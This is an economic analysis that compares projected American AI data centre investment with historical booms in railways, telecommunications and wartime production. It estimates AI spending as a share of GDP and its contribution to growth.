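Railway companies laid about 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and the early 1870s, several times the length of the British network in 1850. Much of it duplicated existing lines or crossed thinly populated states such as Michigan and Wisconsin, where there was little to carry. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends (Fortune, 2026). European investors, who had supplied much of the money, became harder to persuade after 1870. The banker Jay Cooke was trying to raise capital for the Northern Pacific line when his bank failed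 in September 1873, setting off a financial panic.

As in Britain, construction outpaced traffic until outside funding became scarce. Labour again did not limit the pace of construction. Irish immigrants supplied many of the crews, and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln lists 1873 among the downturns in which railways dismissed workers.

American railway building continued after the crash. Settlers and farms eventually filled much of the territory that the lines had reached too early, and the network grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to more than 160,000 in 1890. Companies that built ahead of demand were often right that it would come but expected it too soon, and those that had borrowed still had to pay interest while they waited.

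### The telecommunications boom

In 1996 Congress opened the American telephone business to more competition, just as the internet was becoming popular. New companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable between cities, and established ones expanded to keep up. Capital spending by publicly traded telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to a peak of $121 billion in 2000.

The spending grew 21 percent a year, while the economy grew about 6 percent a year in current dollars. At its peak, the spending equalled about 1.2 percent of GDP. If both had kept growing at those rates, it would have taken another sixteen years to reach 10 percent, so the size of the economy did not cause the boom to end.

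Demand grew fast but fell short of what the builders expected. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. In the late 1990s it was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic that doubles annually grows eightfold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 2,000-fold, so a company that built for the faster rate would have far more capacity than anyone could use.

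By 2002 only 2.7 percent of the fibre was in use. This figure overstates the waste. Most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench and getting permission to dig it, so a sensible company installs many more strands than it needs at first. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, which multiplied the capacity of fibre already in the ground. The main problem was that several companies had laid spare fibre along the same routes, and competition among them drove prices down.

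Many of the new carriers had borrowed heavily, so falling prices left them unable to pay their interest, and lenders stopped financing expansion. Global Crossing and WorldCom both filed for bankruptcy in 2002. *AI Capex in Historical Context* (2026), an anonymous comparison of past build-outs, states that most of the operators that built the networks went bankrupt. This is truer of the new long-distance carriers than of the established local telephone companies, most of which survived.

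Debt made the American telecommunications collapse different from the British railway collapse. A British shareholder could lose everything without the railway missing an interest payment, although the unpaid calls that shareholders owed on their shares were a kind of debt. When American carriers couldn't pay their debts, their networks passed to creditors or to buyers who paid a fraction of the construction cost. The new owners could sell capacity cheaply, and some of the unused fibre came into use years later as traffic grew.

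### Averages and peak years

In the March 2026 draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh compares four American investment booms by their average share of GDP. The last column below multiplies that average by the number of years, including the first and last, to give a rough total for each boom.

| Boom | Years | Average share of GDP, % | Total, % of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4 | 62 |
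| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 | 23 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 | 29 |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2003 | 0.8 | 6 |

Van Nieuwerburgh's highway figure of 1.6 percent of GDP looks too high for the interstates alone and probably includes spending on other roads. American GDP added up to about $14 trillion over those eighteen years, and 1.6 percent of that is about $230 billion. Odlyzko puts the cost of the whole interstate system at $129 billion over 35 years.

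Some sources give much higher figures for railways, including claims that American railway investment peaked at about 6 percent of GDP in a single year. These figures are often second-hand. For example, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz relies on an investment firm's account of a 1960 study by Melville Ulmer. A one-year peak of 6 percent need not contradict an average of 2.4 percent.

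Odlyzko's annual figures for Britain show how much the investment share depends on the period measured. Railway investment was 7.3 percent of GDP in 1847, but averaged 5.0 percent from 1845 to 1849 and 2.1 percent from 1835 to 1860. The 2.1 percent figure is slightly below Van Nieuwerburgh's American average, which also covers twenty-six years. Odlyzko has also put investment in the 1840s boom at 15 to 20 percent of GDP, but that is a total for the whole episode, not a yearly share.

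The peak year is a better guide to how much an economy can shift into one sector quickly, while the long average is better for judging how much it can keep spending there through good years and bad. The two are easy to confuse. In an article about Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, Columbia Business School says that AI investment could average more than the railway boom "at its peak", but the paper's railway figure is an average over a quarter of a century.

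In March, Van Nieuwerburgh projected that AI investment would average 2.8 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032, and the September draft raised this to 3.6 percent. That would exceed all the American averages, but it covers only eight years. British railway investment averaged 3.9 percent of GDP in its highest eight years, from 1845 to 1852. An AI boom of the projected size would therefore be extraordinary for the United States but would have a peacetime precedent in Britain. The American war effort of the 1940s took a far larger share of GDP, under government direction.

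### How long the assets last

A railway cutting or tunnel can stay in use for a century, while an AI chip may be worth little after five years. The same share of GDP therefore buys much less lasting capital in an AI boom than in a railway boom.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data centre itself and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. If the equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts thirty, with each losing value evenly, then after ten years the original equipment is worth nothing and the rest is worth about $1.7 billion, or a fifth of the original cost.

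Buildings and power equipment make up 32 percent of the cost, so if AI spending averages 3.6 percent of GDP, a little over 1 percent of GDP goes into these long-lived assets each year. That is about as much as electrification took and half as much as American railways took. The comparison slightly understates AI investment relative to railways, because railways had short-lived parts too. Locomotives wore out, and British companies began replacing iron rails with steel in the 1860s.

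The buildings may stay useful for less than thirty years, however. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that new chips can need so much more power and cooling that an older data centre becomes expensive to convert. A grid connection or a substation is a safer asset, because almost any later use of the site will need electricity.

The short life of chips affects what happens after a boom more than how fast the boom can proceed. A dollar spent on chips draws on that year's savings just as a dollar spent on tunnels does. But British railway companies could cut investment by more than three-quarters after 1847 and still carry more passengers and goods over the following years, whereas a company that stopped buying chips would have almost no working compute left after five or six years.

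Maintaining the same amount of compute would cost much less than building it, though. If price-performance keeps improving at Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent a year, the same performance will cost about one-seventh as much after five years. The owner of the 200-megawatt campus could then replace its $5.6 billion of equipment with equally powerful equipment for less than $1 billion. Cheap replacements would make it easier to maintain the compute after a crash, but they would also lower the rent that the original chips can earn, which would hurt anyone who lent money against them.

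## American war production, 1940 to 1944

The United States raised military spending from 2.7 percent of GDP in 1940 to 32 percent in 1942, about as fast as any advanced economy has moved resources to a single purpose. The 1940 share was close to the 2.4 percent forecast for the hyperscalers' capex in 2026. British railway companies, by comparison, took three years to raise their investment from 1 percent of GDP to 7 percent.

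The military shares in the table are defence spending, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment*, divided by output, from the Bureau's *Gross Domestic Product*. Growth rates come from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)* and investment from DBnomics' *National defense (line 3)*. The output indices, which start from 100 in 1939, come from the historian Christopher Tassava.

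| Year | Military spending, % of GDP | Military investment, % of GDP | Real GDP growth, % | Aircraft output | Shipbuilding output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 245 | 159 |
| 1941 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 630 | 375 |
| 1942 | 32.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 | 1,706 | 1,091 |
| 1943 | 42.7 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 2,842 | 1,815 |
| 1944 | 43.3 | 16.4 | 7.9 | 2,805 | 1,710 |

Military investment is a better comparison with capex than total military spending, which includes soldiers' pay, food and fuel. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables* puts defence capital much higher, at 30.4 percent of GDP in fiscal 1943, probably because it counts ammunition and other supplies as well as ships, aircraft and buildings. American factories and shipyards built 86,000 aircraft and 19 million tons of ships in 1943, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business*.

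Because the whole economy was growing rapidly, much of the military build-up did not require cuts in other spending. In 1942 nominal GDP grew 28 percent and military spending grew 248 percent. At those rates, other spending would fall if the military's share of GDP at the start of the year was above 28/248, or about 11.4 percent. The share was 11.9 percent, and other spending fell by about 1 percent. If nominal GDP had grown only 5 percent, the same military budget would have forced a 28 percent cut in all other spending.

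### From idle capacity to shortage

The economy could grow so fast partly because the Great Depression had left so much of it idle. About 8.1 million Americans, or 14.6 percent of the civilian labour force, were unemployed in 1940. Counting people on government relief projects as employed lowers the figure to 5.3 million. Shipbuilding had been depressed since 1921, and the industry produced only 71 merchant ships between 1930 and 1936.

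In 1941 the military and civilian economies therefore grew together. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that military spending added 11.3 percentage points to real GDP growth; everything else added about 6. But the war effort was still small when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that the country had by then spent barely 5 percent of its total inflation-adjusted defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war. Manufacturers had completed only one in twelve of the aircraft they would eventually build.

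The economy ran out of slack in 1942. Field describes a shift from surplus to shortage within the year, with producers hoarding materials and production stopping and starting. Military spending contributed 29.4 percentage points to growth in 1942 and 20.2 in 1943. Both figures exceeded the growth of the entire economy, so the rest of the economy shrank in real terms, by roughly 12 percent in 1942 and 5 percent in 1943.

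### How the government moved resources

Car companies had the factories and engineers to make aircraft, but their executives rejected a 1940 proposal by the union leader Walter Reuther to convert. A company that stopped making cars would lose customers to any rival that continued. The government removed this problem early in 1942 by stopping civilian car production. Conversion still took time, and the car companies did not contribute much to aircraft output until 1943.

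Building new factories was risky because a company that built a bomber plant might have no use for it after the war. The government took on most of that risk by financing about two-thirds of wartime investment in manufacturing plant and equipment. Government-owned manufacturing capital rose from 8 percent of the privately owned stock in 1941 to 50 percent in 1944, by Field's figures. The government also lent money through the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which provided the industrialist Henry Kaiser with $300 million for shipyards and other plants, according to Macmillan's *Financing the War*.

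Output of raw materials grew much more slowly than output of weapons. Between 1939 and 1943 aircraft output rose 28-fold, but aluminium output rose less than sixfold and steel output only doubled. Most of the metal for the weapons had to come from other uses. At first the government gave urgent orders a priority rating, which moved them up the queue but didn't ensure that there was enough metal to fill them all.

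The armed forces were also asking for more than industry could produce. Commerce Department economists had a new measure for judging such requests, gross national product, which is closely related to GDP. Their first estimate, in January 1942, helped test whether the economy could support the president's proposed $56 billion defence budget for 1943, according to College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three*. Later that year Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, persuaded the services to reduce their demands.

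The board then introduced the Controlled Materials Plan for steel, copper and aluminium. It compared the expected supply of each metal with what the Army, Navy and other agencies wanted, and gave each agency a fixed quantity. The agencies divided their quantities among contractors, who passed part of them on to their own suppliers. A contractor with an order for tanks received a claim on enough steel to make them. The Roosevelt Institute (2020), a think tank, argues that without such coordination the mobilisation could easily have failed for lack of key inputs, however much the government spent.

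Civilians were earning more and had less to buy. Without government action, they would have bid up prices and drawn labour and materials back into consumer goods. The government taxed away some of this income, raising the number of federal taxpayers from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945. Taxes paid for about 45 percent of the war. The Treasury borrowed the rest, partly by selling war bonds to 85 million people, who in effect agreed to spend later. The federal deficit reached 27.5 percent of GDP in 1943, according to a column on VoxEU, an economics website.

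Officials also froze most prices at their March 1942 levels. Prices could then no longer rise to limit demand, so officials used coupons to ration scarce goods such as petrol and tyres. Inflation fell from an annual rate of 10.3 percent in the six months before April 1942 to 3.5 percent under the controls. It jumped to an annual rate of 28 percent in the six months after the controls lapsed in June 1946, so they had postponed some of the inflation.

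### Learning to build Liberty ships

Shipyards needed workers as well as steel, and their employment rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1.72 million in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*. On the Pacific coast, it grew 32-fold. There were far too few experienced shipbuilders, so the yards changed the work to suit beginners.

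Their main product was the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel that sixteen yards built to one design. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) describes how workers welded large sections together on the ground and cranes then lifted the sections onto the hull. A welder could work on a plate in a convenient position, sometimes with an automatic machine, and repeat the same few tasks on ship after ship. Each hull also spent less time in its berth, so the yard could start the next one sooner.

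| Yard | Labour hours, first ship | Labour hours, last ship | Days, first ship | Days, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 |

Economists usually describe such gains with a learning curve, in which labour per unit falls by a constant fraction *r* each time cumulative output doubles. If the first ship takes *H* hours, ship number *n* takes *H* × (1−*r*)^(log₂ *n*). A wartime study of the yards put *r* at between 12 and 24 percent. Calship built 336 ships, or 8.4 doublings. Its last ship took 27 percent as many hours as its first, so *r* was about 14 percent. The largest gains came early, since the first sixteen ships account for four of the 8.4 doublings.

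A learning curve shows that labour per unit fell as output accumulated, but the cause need not be experience. Thompson found that Calship started its first ships before the yard was finished, and that low productivity on the first dozen or so might explain half of the later improvement. The yard's original plans accounted for only a third of its eventual investment. It added cranes and welding equipment as orders grew, so capital accumulated along with output. Bonuses for fast work also encouraged bad welding, and more than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures.

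In the 1997 draft, Thompson concluded that learning explained almost none of the gain once these factors were accounted for. The published version, Thompson (2001), is more cautious. It finds that estimates of learning are sensitive to the capital data and that yards achieved part of the gain by lowering quality.

Research on aircraft plants is better evidence that pressure itself improved production. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) used shifts in the military's need for different types of aircraft to separate the effect of demand from other causes. Productivity rose mainly in plants already short of capacity, which improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism, while plants with spare capacity mostly used that capacity. In an earlier presentation, Ilzetzki (2021) estimated that each 1 percent of extra demand raised productivity by 0.2 percent, so a plant whose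 orders doubled would become about 15 percent more productive.

Yet manufacturing as a whole seems to have become less efficient. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944. Productivity could fall even as each product became cheaper to make with practice, because workers kept having to switch to goods they didn't know how to make. When shipyards switched from Liberty ships to the newer Victory ships, some had to lay off workers temporarily while they prepared.

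Field's wartime estimates depend on how weapons are valued, and consumers never bought them. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24, and nobody can say exactly how much of the difference was due to inflation rather than a better aircraft. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of that difficulty and also shows a decline, in this case of 1.4 percent a year.

### Unused capacity or lower consumption

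The Roosevelt Institute cites the war as evidence that an economy can supply a crash programme from its untapped potential, without taking resources from other needs. Official figures partly support this. Real consumer spending was slightly higher in 1943 than in 1941, despite an enormous military build-up. But private investment, where most of the cuts fell, dropped by 64 percent in real terms as the country put off building houses and replacing civilian machinery.

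The economist Robert Higgs considers this picture far too favourable. His *Wartime Socialization of Investment* (2004) reports that net private investment from 1942 to 1945 was minus $6.2 billion, while net government investment was $99.4 billion, most of which had little value beyond winning the war. Higgs also objects to wartime GDP as a measure. Market prices partly reflect what products are worth to buyers, but the government set wartime prices and was the only buyer of bombers. Official price indices also missed black markets and declining quality. With a price index that corrects for some of this, consumption per person fell by about 6 percent between 1941 and 1943. If one leaves out military spending, on the grounds that it is a cost of survival and satisfies no one's wants, output fell by 14 percent.

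The end of the war supports Higgs's point about living standards. Real GDP fell 11.6 percent in 1946, the second-largest fall in a series that starts in 1930, but unemployment stayed low and civilians could buy cars again. Higgs's criticism matters less for judging how many resources an economy can move, because one can count workers without putting a price on the weapons they make.

Soldiers, civilian employees of the military and workers in defence industries rose from 1.8 percent of the labour force in fiscal 1940 to about 40 percent in 1944, an increase of roughly 25 million people. Unemployment fell by 7.5 million, and the total labour force, including the armed forces, grew by about 10 million as women, teenagers and retired people took jobs. The remaining 8 million or so must have come from other civilian jobs. By this rough count, unused labour supplied about two-thirds of the increase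 and the civilian economy one-third. The average work week in manufacturing also rose from 38 to 45 hours.

### What a private build-out lacks

An economy near full employment has no reserve of unemployed workers like the one America had in 1940, so a build-out of AI compute has to attract most of its workers from other employers by paying more. Data centre companies also have to outbid rival users of metal, because they can't forbid competing uses of labour or materials as the wartime government could.

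A chip maker that doubles its capacity bears the loss if demand disappears, so it may reasonably expand more slowly than its customers would like. The same risk held back the car companies, but during the war the government bore it. The government could also finance factories without expecting customers to repay the cost, whereas the hyperscalers' investors want a return.

The AI build-out, however, would shift a much smaller share of GDP than the war did. Military investment rose by 18 percentage points of GDP in three years, while AI spending growing 70 percent a year from 2.4 percent of GDP would rise by about 8 points. AI companies can also import chips, and they do not have to compete for workers with armed forces growing to 12 million people. An increase of 8 points is large, but the war shows that an economy can physically reallocate that much.

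A government that wanted a faster build-out could use many of the wartime methods. It could pay for chip factories and power plants in advance, guarantee to buy their output, train workers, and give data centres first claim on scarce equipment. To make room for these projects at full employment, it would also have to restrain other spending by raising taxes or stopping other construction. Americans accepted such measures during a war for survival but might not accept them for data centres.

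Government powers would also do little to shorten the time it takes to build. Calship took more than thirteen months from breaking ground to delivering its first ship, and Field dates the peak of the whole mobilisation to November 1943, almost two years after Pearl Harbor. A shipyard is fairly simple to build, and its workers could learn to weld on the job. Industries with more complicated equipment and longer training would probably respond more slowly, even to a government with wartime powers.

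## AI data centre investment in the national accounts, 2023 to 2032

Estimates of American AI investment in 2026 range from less than 1 percent of GDP to more than 2 percent, mostly because they count different spending. Wachter and Wachter's forecast for the five hyperscalers comes to 2.4 percent. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives 1.8 percent, and Epoch AI found about 0.8 percent in early 2026.

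### Company spending

Wachter and Wachter took the five companies' capex from their financial filings and forecasts. The table gives it in billions of dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
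| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The total hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, then rose 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. The forecast for 2026 implies growth of 98 percent. Spending was 0.6 percent of US GDP in 2022, 0.8 percent in 2024 and 1.2 percent in 2025, and it would reach 2.4 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. The later shares are slightly too high because Wachter and Wachter assume that nominal GDP grows only 3 percent a year. If GDP grows 5 percent a year after 2025, the 2027 share is 3.2 percent.

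Four of the companies published forecasts for 2026, and analysts supplied the one for Microsoft. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter inferred that year's spending from existing commitments. Amazon, for example, has agreements covering 2 GW of capacity for OpenAI and 5 GW for Anthropic. The value of leases Microsoft had signed but that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Such contracts make a sudden halt in spending in 2027 unlikely, but they only roughly indicate spending in any one year because some of Microsoft's leases start as late as 2031.

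Forecasts for 2026 rose as the year went on. Wachter and Wachter's forecast of $755 billion dates from June. By August the analysts' consensus for the hyperscalers was $794 billion, according to Goldman Sachs, and in September Van Nieuwerburgh expected more than $800 billion. In October the research firm TrendForce forecast $957 billion, 106 percent more than in 2025, for nine companies: the five American hyperscalers and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce also raised its forecast of growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent, which would take the nine companies past $1.5 trillion. That is still much slower growth than TrendForce expects for 2026. Wachter and Wachter also expect growth to be much slower in 2027, at 44 percent.

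### Why the shares of GDP differ

Hyperscaler capex includes warehouses, offices and foreign sites, and leaves out some American AI spending. Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller data centre owners, including CoreWeave, spent another $38 billion in 2025, by Wachter and Wachter's count.

Goldman Sachs' economists tried to correct for all of this. They subtracted what the hyperscalers had spent in 2022, because the bank's analysts think nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. They then added spending by other companies, public and private, American and foreign, and used the locations of announced projects to divide the total between countries. They estimated AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion worldwide, or 0.9 percent of world GDP, including $581 billion in the United States. By their estimate, the consensus figure of $794 billion is about $200 billion below the world total and $200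 billion above the American one. They got similar totals from two other methods, one using the profits of companies that supply the build-out and the other official investment and trade data.

Epoch AI worked mainly from national statistics. It added up American spending on data centre construction, networking equipment and computers, counting only the computer spending above its earlier trend. It estimated that trend by projecting forward the change in computers' share of GDP between 2015 and 2022. Some of the excess may be unrelated to AI, but companies may also have cut back on ordinary computers, in which case the method understates AI spending.

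Three adjustments to Wachter and Wachter's forecast bring it close to Epoch AI's figure.

| Measure | $ billion a year | % of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies' worldwide capex, 2026 forecast | 755 | 2.4 |
| After subtracting their 2022 capex | 600 | 1.9 |
| US part of the remainder, at 70 percent | 420 | 1.3 |
| The same measure in early 2026 | 290 | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 | 250 | 0.8 |

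The 70 percent is the American share that Epoch AI uses for networking equipment, and it roughly matches where the hyperscalers spend their money. The adjustment for timing matters because spending is rising fast. The same method puts American AI spending at about $160 billion in 2025, and steady growth to $420 billion in 2026 gives an annual rate of about $290 billion early in 2026. Goldman Sachs' $581 billion is higher than $420 billion mostly because it includes more companies.

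Official statistics may also miss some of the investment. *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* (Klein, 2025) found that spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had made US GDP 0.2 to 0.3 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been on the earlier trend. Klein thought the true effect was about 0.6 percent, because the statistics did not seem to capture all of the five companies' capex. But the table leaves a gap of only about 0.1 percent of GDP for early 2026, which is smaller than it should be if statisticians were missing as much as Klein suspected, and is within the error of such a rough calculation.

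### Imported servers

Statisticians can measure GDP by adding up what people spend on final goods and services:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is consumption, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. Spending $4 million on imported servers raises both I and M by $4 million, so GDP stays the same. Subtracting M only removes the foreign production already counted in I, and does not mean that imports make the economy smaller.

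Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Scaling up his breakdown for a 200-megawatt campus gives $28 billion for computing equipment, $11 billion for the buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure. If all the computing equipment came from abroad and everything else was produced in the United States, building the campus would add $13 billion to US GDP. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because companies such as Nvidia design their chips in the United States and earn large profits on them. Those profits belong in US GDP even when the chips are made in Taiwan, though the statistics may not record them fully as exports.

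In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three economists at the Bank of Italy, calculated how much of the boom in the first three quarters of 2025 remained after subtracting imports. Their figures cover investment in information-processing equipment and software, not all of which was for AI. Growth rates in the table are annualised.

| Quarter of 2025 | Growth in computer investment, % | Growth in computer imports, % | Contribution of technology investment to GDP growth after imports, points |
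|---|---|---|---|
| First | 104 | 236 | 0.3 |
| Second | 62 | 47 | 0.6 |
| Third | 46 | 24 | 0.2 |

Before subtracting imports, the contribution in the first quarter was more than one percentage point. Computer investment grew fastest in that quarter, but imports grew even faster and offset most of the gain.

### How much of US growth comes from AI

Some of the best-known claims about AI and growth do not subtract imports. The economist Jason Furman said that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the increase in American demand in the first half of 2025. J.P. Morgan credited AI capex with 1.1 percentage points of growth. Carpinelli and colleagues, who quote both figures, put the contribution after subtracting imports at around 20 percent of GDP growth over the first nine months of the year, though their rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15 percent.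 The research firm Evercore ISI found a similar share for the first half, compared with 70 percent if imports were not subtracted.

Sources also disagree about AI's share of US growth at the end of 2025. In March 2026 Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all growth in the fourth quarter. Wachter and Wachter, using an estimate by Pantheon Macroeconomics, put AI's share at about one-fifth. They were measuring growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, which was 2.2 percent, so AI contributed a little over 0.4 points. Growth in the fourth quarter alone was much lower. GDP grew at annual rates of −0.6, 3.8 and 4.3 percent in the first three quarters of 2025, which implies a rate of only about 1.3 percent in the fourth. An AI contribution of just over one point, which is plausible before subtracting imports, would be nearly all of that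 growth.

Percentage points are a better measure of data centre investment's contribution to GDP growth than shares of growth. A share can look very large simply because the rest of the economy had a weak quarter, and it is meaningless when GDP falls, as it did in early 2025.

In the adjusted company figures, American AI spending rises from about $160 billion in 2025 to $420 billion in 2026, an increase equal to 0.9 percent of 2025 GDP. If imports make up 60 percent of the spending, a little less than computing equipment's share of the cost of a campus, then on a rough estimate the increase adds about 0.3 percentage points to nominal GDP growth in 2026. The contribution would probably be somewhat larger with the wider set of companies that Goldman Sachs counts.

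None of these estimates measures how much slower the economy would have grown without AI, because some of the builders and lenders would have found other projects. Wachter and Wachter report that equipment investment excluding AI would have declined, and Carpinelli and colleagues find that investment in housing and in business structures fell during the first three quarters of 2025. AI may have drawn money and workers away from those uses, or they may have been weak for other reasons. If they were weak for other reasons, GDP without the AI boom would have been lower by roughly AI's contribution in the accounts.

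### When spending stops rising

Investment contributes to GDP growth only when it increases. If AI spending starts the year at a share *s* of GDP and grows at a rate *g*, and imports make up a fraction *m* of it, its contribution to GDP growth is *s* × *g* × (1−*m*). A company that spends $100 billion in each of two years adds nothing to growth in the second year, although its spending still supports the same number of jobs.

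Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment in the United States will rise from 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. The table shows how much this would add to nominal growth if GDP grows 5 percent a year and *m* is 60 percent. The two rows for 2029 are illustrations.

| Year | AI investment, % of GDP | Growth in AI investment, % | Contribution before imports, points | Contribution after imports, points |
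|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5 | 46 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2028 | 2.8 | 18 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2029, spending flat | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029, spending falls by a quarter | 2.0 | −25 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The contribution of AI data centre investment to growth halves in 2028, even though spending reaches a new high. If spending then fell by a quarter, the direct effect would be to lower growth by about 0.3 percentage points. That is much less than growth falls in a recession, largely because foreign suppliers would lose most of the orders. The calculation leaves out what lower share prices and lost jobs would do to other spending.

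In August, Goldman Sachs' indicators showed no sign of a slowdown. Its economists track Taiwanese and South Korean imports of chip-making equipment, memory purchases, the rental price of AI chips and other measures, all of which were near the top of their range since 2022. These measures help forecast the next few quarters at most.

Once built, data centres also add to GDP by producing services. A consumer's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and computing sold to a foreign company counts as an export. If an American car maker buys the same computing, the purchase is an intermediate cost, and GDP rises only if the car maker produces more as a result.

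Carpinelli and colleagues argue that these services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment. By their figures, a rack of 72 AI chips costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building and cooling, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies list a year's rental at between $6.6 million and $10.1 million, so a fully used rack would pay for itself in less than a year. But even the lower price works out at more than $10 per chip per hour, and large customers generally negotiate discounts. Foreign sales were not yet growing rapidly either, as American exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, were only 11 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

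The estimate is probably too optimistic, but it shows how AI could keep contributing to growth after spending levels off, because sales of computing could rise with the stock of working chips.

### The 183-gigawatt projection

Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 draft, which extends further into the future than the company forecasts, projects that the United States will complete 183 GW of data centre capacity between 2025 and 2032. Investment over those eight years would total $10.3 trillion, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year.

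At $41 billion per GW, 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. The $10.3 trillion estimate is higher partly because Van Nieuwerburgh assumes the cost per GW rises 4 percent a year, as he explained in an interview that 许 translated into Chinese in *史上最大投资潮*. It also includes money that companies will spend by 2032 on another 118 GW due to open later.

Van Nieuwerburgh explained that the cost per GW can rise even as computing power gets cheaper every year, because a gigawatt measures electricity, not computation. Newer chips do more work with each watt, but a rack of them also costs more. He expects developers to respond to cheaper computation by using more of it, so he does not think better chips will reduce the total cost.

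In March, Van Nieuwerburgh projected 200 GW at the same $41 billion per gigawatt, for a total of $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP a year. The September total is higher even though the capacity is lower. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the March draft. The steps are approximate because the table spreads construction evenly over the eight years and treats the last $1.7 trillion as spending on later projects.

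| Change in assumptions | Total investment, $ trillion | Average share of GDP, % |
|---|---|---|
| March draft: 200 GW at constant cost | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| 183 GW instead of 200 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Cost per GW rises 4 percent a year | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Spending by 2032 on projects that open later | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Nominal GDP grows a little over 4 percent a year instead of 5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |

Counting unfinished projects causes the largest change, and is reasonable because a company pays for much of a data centre before it opens. GDP growth matters less. Van Nieuwerburgh said in the interview that the share would still be about 3 percent if AI raised real growth to 4 percent a year.

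The September draft also revises two historical comparisons, without changing the ranking. It puts American railway investment at 2.2 percent of GDP for 1870 to 1890 and telecommunications at 1.1 percent, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

### How many announced projects get built

The projection depends most on how much of the announced capacity developers will build. EconoTimes reports that Van Nieuwerburgh's central case has 183 GW opening by 2032, 117 GW opening later and 227 GW never opening. Of this 527 GW total, 35 percent is in service by 2032. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) gives the same percentage for the announced capacity that may be built, based on an estimate covering thousands of planned facilities. The two figures may share a source,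 so the match is weak confirmation.

There are good reasons to discount announcements heavily. In Texas, requests for grid connections exceed five times the state's existing electricity supply, partly because some developers are considering several sites for one project. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, describes an oversupply of early-stage projects, many without financing, equipment orders or a study of how they would connect to the grid. Responding to reports that half of the capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, it argues that most of that capacity had no realistic chance of opening that year anyway. If so, the established companies could still build quickly despite cancellations on that scale.

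Each 10 GW added to or removed from the 2032 total changes average annual investment by about 0.17 percent of GDP. If developers built all 527 GW by 2032, they would spend nearly 9 percent of GDP a year for eight years, more than the 7.3 percent that British railway companies spent in their peak year.

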